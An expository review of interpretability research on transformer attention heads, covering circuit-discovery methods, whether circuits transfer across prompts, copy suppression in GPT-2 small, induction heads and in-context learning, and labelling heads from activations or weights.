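A head's attention from one token to another depends on a score. If x is the residual stream at the token that is attending, y is the stream at the token it attends to, and Ω is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, then:

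score = xᵀ Ω y = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

The second form comes from a standard way of splitting a matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ. The streams x and y are sums of what earlier components wrote, so the score breaks down into many small terms, each of which can be traced to one component writing along one direction. Franco and colleagues call such a contribution a signal. They remove signals, starting with those that seem to matter most, until the head no longer attends to the token. They add the signals they had to remove to the circuit, then repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

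One study compared circuits across Mary-and-John prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, ABBA and BABA, grouping the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order, and wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. A prompt change that has little effect on the circuit in one model may therefore matter in another.

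In GPT-2 small, the two clusters share many signals. Name mover 9.9 copies the recipient's name in both, but it receives very different signals in each. In BABA prompts, the recipient is the second of the two names. Four heads mark that name with a signal that the automatic labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses this signal to find the name. In ABBA prompts, the recipient comes first, so the same signal would mark the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about parallel structure.

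The descriptions deserve less trust than the clusters. A language model wrote each description from texts in which the signal was strong, and a language model also judged whether it fitted. By that test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The comparison of the signals reaching head 9.9 doesn't depend on the descriptions, because it uses the directions themselves.

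In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese also used many of the same components but partly different signals. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of relatedness, but they are based on only six pairs of languages.

### Different connections, same computation

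Bayat Makou and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that every difference between circuits is a difference in mechanism. They kept the task and the form of the prompt fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so a model has no obvious need for two mechanisms.

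One study ran ACDC three times on each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control condition, in each of five Pythia models. This produced 75 circuits.

At first the circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Circuits for rare words were also larger in four of the five models.

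To find out whether this mattered, the researchers took the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. They added the connections that had appeared in only one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band the connections came from

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. If they did something special for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. The lowest efficiency, 81%, came from the smallest model, which got only 30% to 67% of the prompts right to begin with. The connections also changed from run to run, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs on the same band.

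A second test replaced the model's internal activity at the last word with its activity on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, so the later layers could evidently use the result from either band.

Redundancy explains how this can happen. When either of two heads is enough, as in the earlier example, ACDC may keep only one, and a slightly different set of words can change which one it keeps. The resulting circuits contain different heads and connections, but they carry the same information to the same place for the same purpose.

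To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two distinct mechanisms. They trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. With one cue, the model had to copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word in the prompt. With the other, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. In six trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two cues differed in both function and structure, so the method can detect a real difference. However, copying and recall are very different operations, and a subtler difference would be harder to find. On the main task, the test could reliably detect only advantages of more than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

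The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, changing how common the subject noun was. The circuits again differed in structure and transferred broadly.

A lenient test can also make transfer look better than it is. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search had discarded. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the core's own connections. A circuit that seems to work on new prompts may therefore do so because of connections outside the circuit.

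### Which result applies to a new template?

The findings are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the template fixed. Their result supports the usual practice of filling one template with many words, at least for copying and agreement. It gives little evidence about whether a circuit holds for a new sentence structure, or for a prompt that asks for the eighth object instead of the first.

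Counting shared connections isn't enough to tell whether circuits transfer between prompts. In the 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 0.54 for circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs with no transfer. Overlap alone therefore could not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. Shared components don't prove a shared mechanism either, as head 9.9 illustrates.

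The near-zero overlap between agreement templates is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The next step would be to run each group's circuits on the other group's prompts, testing only the selected connections. If the circuits worked, the two groups would resemble the frequency bands. Failure would mean that the model needs different connections for the two kinds of sentence.

If a circuit fails on other prompts, there is still some doubt about whether the model uses a different mechanism for them. The entity-binding circuit that dropped to 0.27 clearly lacks something the model needs for the eighth object, but the model could be following the same steps through different heads. To find out, a researcher would have to work out what information the heads in each circuit pass on, using controlled prompts like those Wang and colleagues used to separate names from locations.

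### Heads that serve more than one task

Researchers worried from the start that each circuit might apply only to its own narrow task, in which case tracing one would reveal little about the model as a whole. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the Mary-and-John task with one about coloured objects. A typical prompt in the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then contains a question about the pencil's colour. A solved example comes first to show the model that it should answer with a colour.

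They traced both circuits by path patching in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, where they also reproduced the original names circuit. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) mattered for both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an answer from earlier in the text. The tasks differ mainly in the heads that act between these two steps. The names task uses inhibition heads to steer the copying heads away from the wrong name, while the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads to pass them information about which object the question refers to.

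The heads shared by the two tasks might do different jobs in each, so Merullo and colleagues tested their function directly. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads also responded as expected from the names circuit. These results are much better evidence of a reusable mechanism than the 78% overlap in heads.

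Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, give a reason not to rely on overlap figures alone. Two circuits might share a component because the tasks share an algorithm, or because the model needs that component for nearly everything. Li and Subramani compared six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the top 10% of heads and feed-forward blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

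With EAP-IG, these circuits were very consistent, typically covering 88.6% of the components selected for a single example. But they were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When the researchers instead selected individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks, a task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a typical example, but ablating it lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit.

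These results concern feed-forward blocks more than attention heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, which many heads do when they have no useful information to move. The other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task.

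The search method also made a large difference. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but the circuits that EAP-IG and a second method, RelP, found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for different templates or tasks can therefore be compared only if the same search method found them.

### What happens when the data are mixed?

One template may give too narrow a result. A varied dataset may help, but a search that returns one circuit for the whole dataset can merge several mechanisms with no sign that they are separate.

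Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks in equal parts. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for addition and for entity binding barely worked on each other's prompts, but a circuit from the mixture worked on both:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

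The connections in the mixed circuit suggest that the search mostly combined the addition and entity-binding circuits. Of these connections, 15% also appeared in only the addition circuit, 55% in only the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the search had found one mechanism for both tasks.

In this case the researchers knew that the data contained two tasks. To handle data where nobody knows, they propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits:

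1. Score every connection separately for each example.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Reduce these patterns to 20 numbers per example and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar ones.
4. Find a circuit for each group with an ordinary search method.

The method worked well on mixtures of different tasks. For GPT-2 small, on a mix of Mary-and-John prompts and repeated sequences, it formed seven groups, none of which contained examples of both tasks.

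Within a single task, the results were less convincing. The method separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of these, the new circuits also divided clearly, with different circuits working on each version. But random groups also showed some division of this kind in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, grouping by connections did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping. The researchers also had to fix the number of groups in advance, because the automatic criterion split these datasets too finely. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems right.

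Causal head gating probably also risks merging mechanisms. It fits one gate per head to the total loss over a dataset, so it would keep a head open if the head mattered for any large part of the data. In the earlier simplified case, a head had to lower the average loss per prompt by at least 0.6 to stay open. Suppose a dataset is half addition and half entity binding. One head lowers the loss by 3 on the addition prompts only, and another lowers it by 3 on the entity binding prompts only. Each lowers the average loss by 1.5, so both stay open and the method labels both as facilitating. The scores don't show that the two heads never work together. If addition made up only a tenth of the data, its head would lower the average loss by 0.3 and the method would label it irrelevant.

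That is inferred from the formula and has not been tested. Rai and colleagues tested methods that score connections, using counterfactual prompts and the logit difference, but a researcher could easily adapt their experiment by fitting gates on each half of a mixture and on the whole, then measuring the loss of all three sets of gates on new text from both halves. If the mixed gates worked on both halves and the separate ones only on their own half, the mixture would have hidden a real division. Comparing the lists of open heads would not be enough, because those lists vary with the random seed even when the data stay the same.

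## What do heads turn out to do in ordinary text?

In ordinary text, some heads do a more general job than their label from a template study suggests, and many do several unrelated jobs. The best-documented example of a more general job is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues called a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the right name in the Mary-and-John task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that it can lower the score of almost any word, not just names.

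They describe the mechanism in three steps. Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

The names task is a special case. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. The head looks harmful on the template because the word it suppresses is always the right answer. In ordinary text, the word it suppresses is often wrong, and the head lowers the model's loss overall.

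The template couldn't have revealed this. The words GPT-2 small was about to copy in those prompts were names, so a head that suppresses names would produce the same results as one that suppresses whatever the model is about to copy.

### Testing copy suppression on web text

To find where the head matters most, McDougall and colleagues replaced its output with its average and sorted the next-token predictions by how much the loss rose. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of a sample from this group, all three steps were visible: one of the model's ten most likely next tokens at that stage of the model was already in the text, it was among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

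Two further tests used only the head's weights. The first measured which tokens the head would suppress if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten suppressed most. The second measured where the head would attend if the model were predicting a particular token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it would attend most to an earlier copy of that token.

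The final test removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The researchers restricted the contributions that the head collects from earlier tokens in two ways:

- **Where the head reads.** They kept the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with averages.
- **What the head writes.** From each contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

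They then compared the result with removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

share explained = 1 − (average KL divergence with the restricted head / average KL divergence with the head's effect averaged out)

Restricting the head to copy suppression preserved 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. Most of the loss therefore comes from things the head writes that copy suppression doesn't explain.

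The 76.9% is closer to a share of variance explained than to a share of the head's output. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so the remaining 23.1% corresponds to a typical error of about √0.231, or 48% of the size of the head's full effect. The figure is still strong evidence for the main role, especially since it rose to 88.1% in the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most. But the account doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a word, or by how much.

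Copy suppression explains some findings from other prompts. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct next token more than any other head in GPT-2 small does. On the names task, when researchers ablate the name movers, the two negative name movers no longer have a strong prediction to suppress. They therefore suppress less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair.

It is less clear why the model learns such a head. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than any other head, which fits the original guess by Wang and colleagues that negative name movers prevent confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues caution that the reduction could be a side effect of correcting earlier layers that copy too readily.

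### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, make the broader argument that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, by which they mean a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text.

They identify these heads by whether they continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. In real text, a head could seem to do this just by attending to words that plausibly come next. Random tokens rule this out because no token is more plausible than another. A common version of the test uses 50 random tokens followed by the same 50:

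induction score = average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy

In "lamp river cloud lamp river cloud", for example, the second "lamp" should attend to the first "river".

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compare the loss at two positions in ordinary text:

in-context learning score = average loss on the 500th token − average loss on the 50th token

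If the loss is 3.4 at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th, the score is 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4, so the extra context helps. Like other loss-based measures, the score needs no template, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the context.

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early in training, during the same short period in which the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor the larger gap. Induction heads normally rely on previous-token heads in an earlier layer, so a single layer isn't enough to form them.

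For small models, the researchers could test whether the heads caused the improvement. In attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers also changed the architecture so that a head's keys could mix information from the current and previous tokens, which allows induction within one layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement too. The ablation evidence is weaker for small models with feed-forward layers, because removing a head can disrupt a feed-forward layer that uses its output.

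Olsson and colleagues report no ablation results for the largest models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models have more heads to test, and each test takes more compute. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, compared with 200 for the small ones. The evidence for the large models is mostly that induction heads and the lower loss on late tokens appear together. Both could have a common cause, such as the model learning more generally to combine heads from different layers. Olsson and colleagues describe this part of their case as correlational.

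### Where the induction claim stands

Later ablations in larger models support a narrower claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They distinguished the loss difference between early and late tokens from few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model performs a task correctly after seeing examples of it. They also compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task.

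Few heads were both top induction heads and top function-vector heads, but the top heads of each type usually scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other type's measure. Ablating induction heads could therefore do damage by removing some function-vector heads as well. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as little as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In models above 345 million parameters, however, ablating induction heads affected the loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as the models grew.

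The choice of measure therefore explains much of the disagreement. Induction heads help a model predict later tokens in web text, but that doesn't make them the main heads for learning a task from examples. They still matter a lot when the task is to predict recurring tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect in any of the models.

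A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had scored highly on induction earlier in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads appear later when training contexts are longer.

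The random-token test can show that an induction head continues repeated sequences, but random tokens have no meaning, so even in a finished model the test can't show whether the head also matches by meaning. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the test and also matched words across English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task.

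### Labelling every head from text

These studies began with a particular head or type of head. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) instead inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the texts where it is strongest.

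Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all its heads side by side. Each feature then has a segment for every head, and the length of a segment shows how much that head contributes:

head's share of a feature = length of the head's segment / total length of all segments

For each head, the researchers read the texts for the ten features with the highest shares. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

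The researchers checked one of these heads without the autoencoder. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the names circuit, had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. They built a small dataset for each behaviour and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the next-token loss most on both datasets.

The 90% estimate is less secure than this result because it depends on people judging whether ten features belong together, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some patterns. For example, someone sorting features by topic might see no connection between those for suppressing "love", "Adobe" and "Beijing", although copy suppression covers all three, so the number of jobs we count for a head depends partly on how general a description we allow.

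Features can also show differences between heads that share a label. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.5 responds when a single token repeats, while head 5.1 mostly responds only to repeats of at least two tokens. In real text with a longer repeat, the researchers replaced one of the repeated tokens so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. This fits the names circuit, which includes head 5.5 but not head 5.1, since only the giver's name repeats there.

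Features from web text also corrected a detail of that circuit. Wang and colleagues thought the location signal probably encoded the distance between the two mentions of the giver. The features suggested that it instead encoded whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and". Testing this again required controlled prompts. Kissane and colleagues patched the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention, using prompts with different names and with extra text at the start and between the two mentions. These prompts changed the distance but kept the name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, measured relative to zeroing those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

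### Labelling heads from weights alone

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, label heads without running the model. Their method, MAPS, computes a large table for each head:

M = E × W × U

The matrix E turns tokens into vectors, the head's fixed matrix W maps what the head reads to what it writes, and U turns vectors into logits. In the product EWU, the entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head raises the logit of "Paris" when it attends to "France". Wang and colleagues used a similar calculation to check that name movers copy names, but MAPS applies it to every head and to 20 relations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense.

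For most of the models, a target counts as a match if it is among the ten tokens with the highest scores for its source. A head counts as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs match. To test the labels, Elhelo and Geva zeroed the heads with the highest scores and measured accuracy on prompts that required the relation. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Intact model | Heads for the relation removed | Same number of random heads removed |
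|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Copying a name | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |

Removing the capital-city heads didn't lower accuracy on the control tasks, so their effect was quite specific. Removing the comparative heads lowered control-task accuracy from 92% to 63%, so some of those heads also contribute to other tasks.

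Some labelled heads had relations from more than one category (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic or translation). Their share ranged from 38% in GPT-2 XL to 11% in the Llama 3.1 models. These figures are compatible with the 90% from Kissane and colleagues, because MAPS could find only the 20 relations on its list and this count leaves out heads with several relations that all belong to one category.

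In an open-ended version, Elhelo and Geva also listed the tokens that each head affects most and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of the cases that people checked, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern.

MAPS shows what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but not when it attends there. A name mover and an induction head can both copy the token they attend to, so their tables could look alike even though they attend to it under different conditions. In GPT-2 small, MAPS correctly identified the known name movers and negative name movers, along with 25 other heads that perform similar operations. Without knowing when those 25 heads attend to names, we can't tell whether the original circuit analysis missed them or the names task doesn't use them. The method also misses functions that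 token pairs can't express, such as tracking positions. Elhelo and Geva found fewer interpretable heads in early layers.

### Rare behaviours get lost in broad text

Studying a head on web text shows what it usually does, but can hide behaviours that matter only occasionally. If a head lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, its average benefit is 0.0002 per token. A head that lowers the loss by 0.001 on every token would look five times as important. Olsson and colleagues make the same point about training, noting that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

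Sorting predictions by a head's effect, as McDougall and colleagues did, helps only partly. Even if all the rare cases in this example fell into the top 5%, they would make up only one in 500 of that group, and someone who read 100 examples from it would probably see none. A high average score for a proposed mechanism doesn't rule out rare behaviour either, because head 10.7 could do something quite different on one prediction in 10,000 without noticeably changing the 76.9%.

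A template avoids this dilution by making every prompt an example of the behaviour. But the researcher has to suspect the behaviour first, and may then mistake it for the head's whole role. Testing head 10.2 only on names would suggest that it is a backup name mover, and testing it on numbered images would suggest that it copies digits. Both labels would be correct for the prompts tested, but neither would give a researcher a reason to test web addresses.
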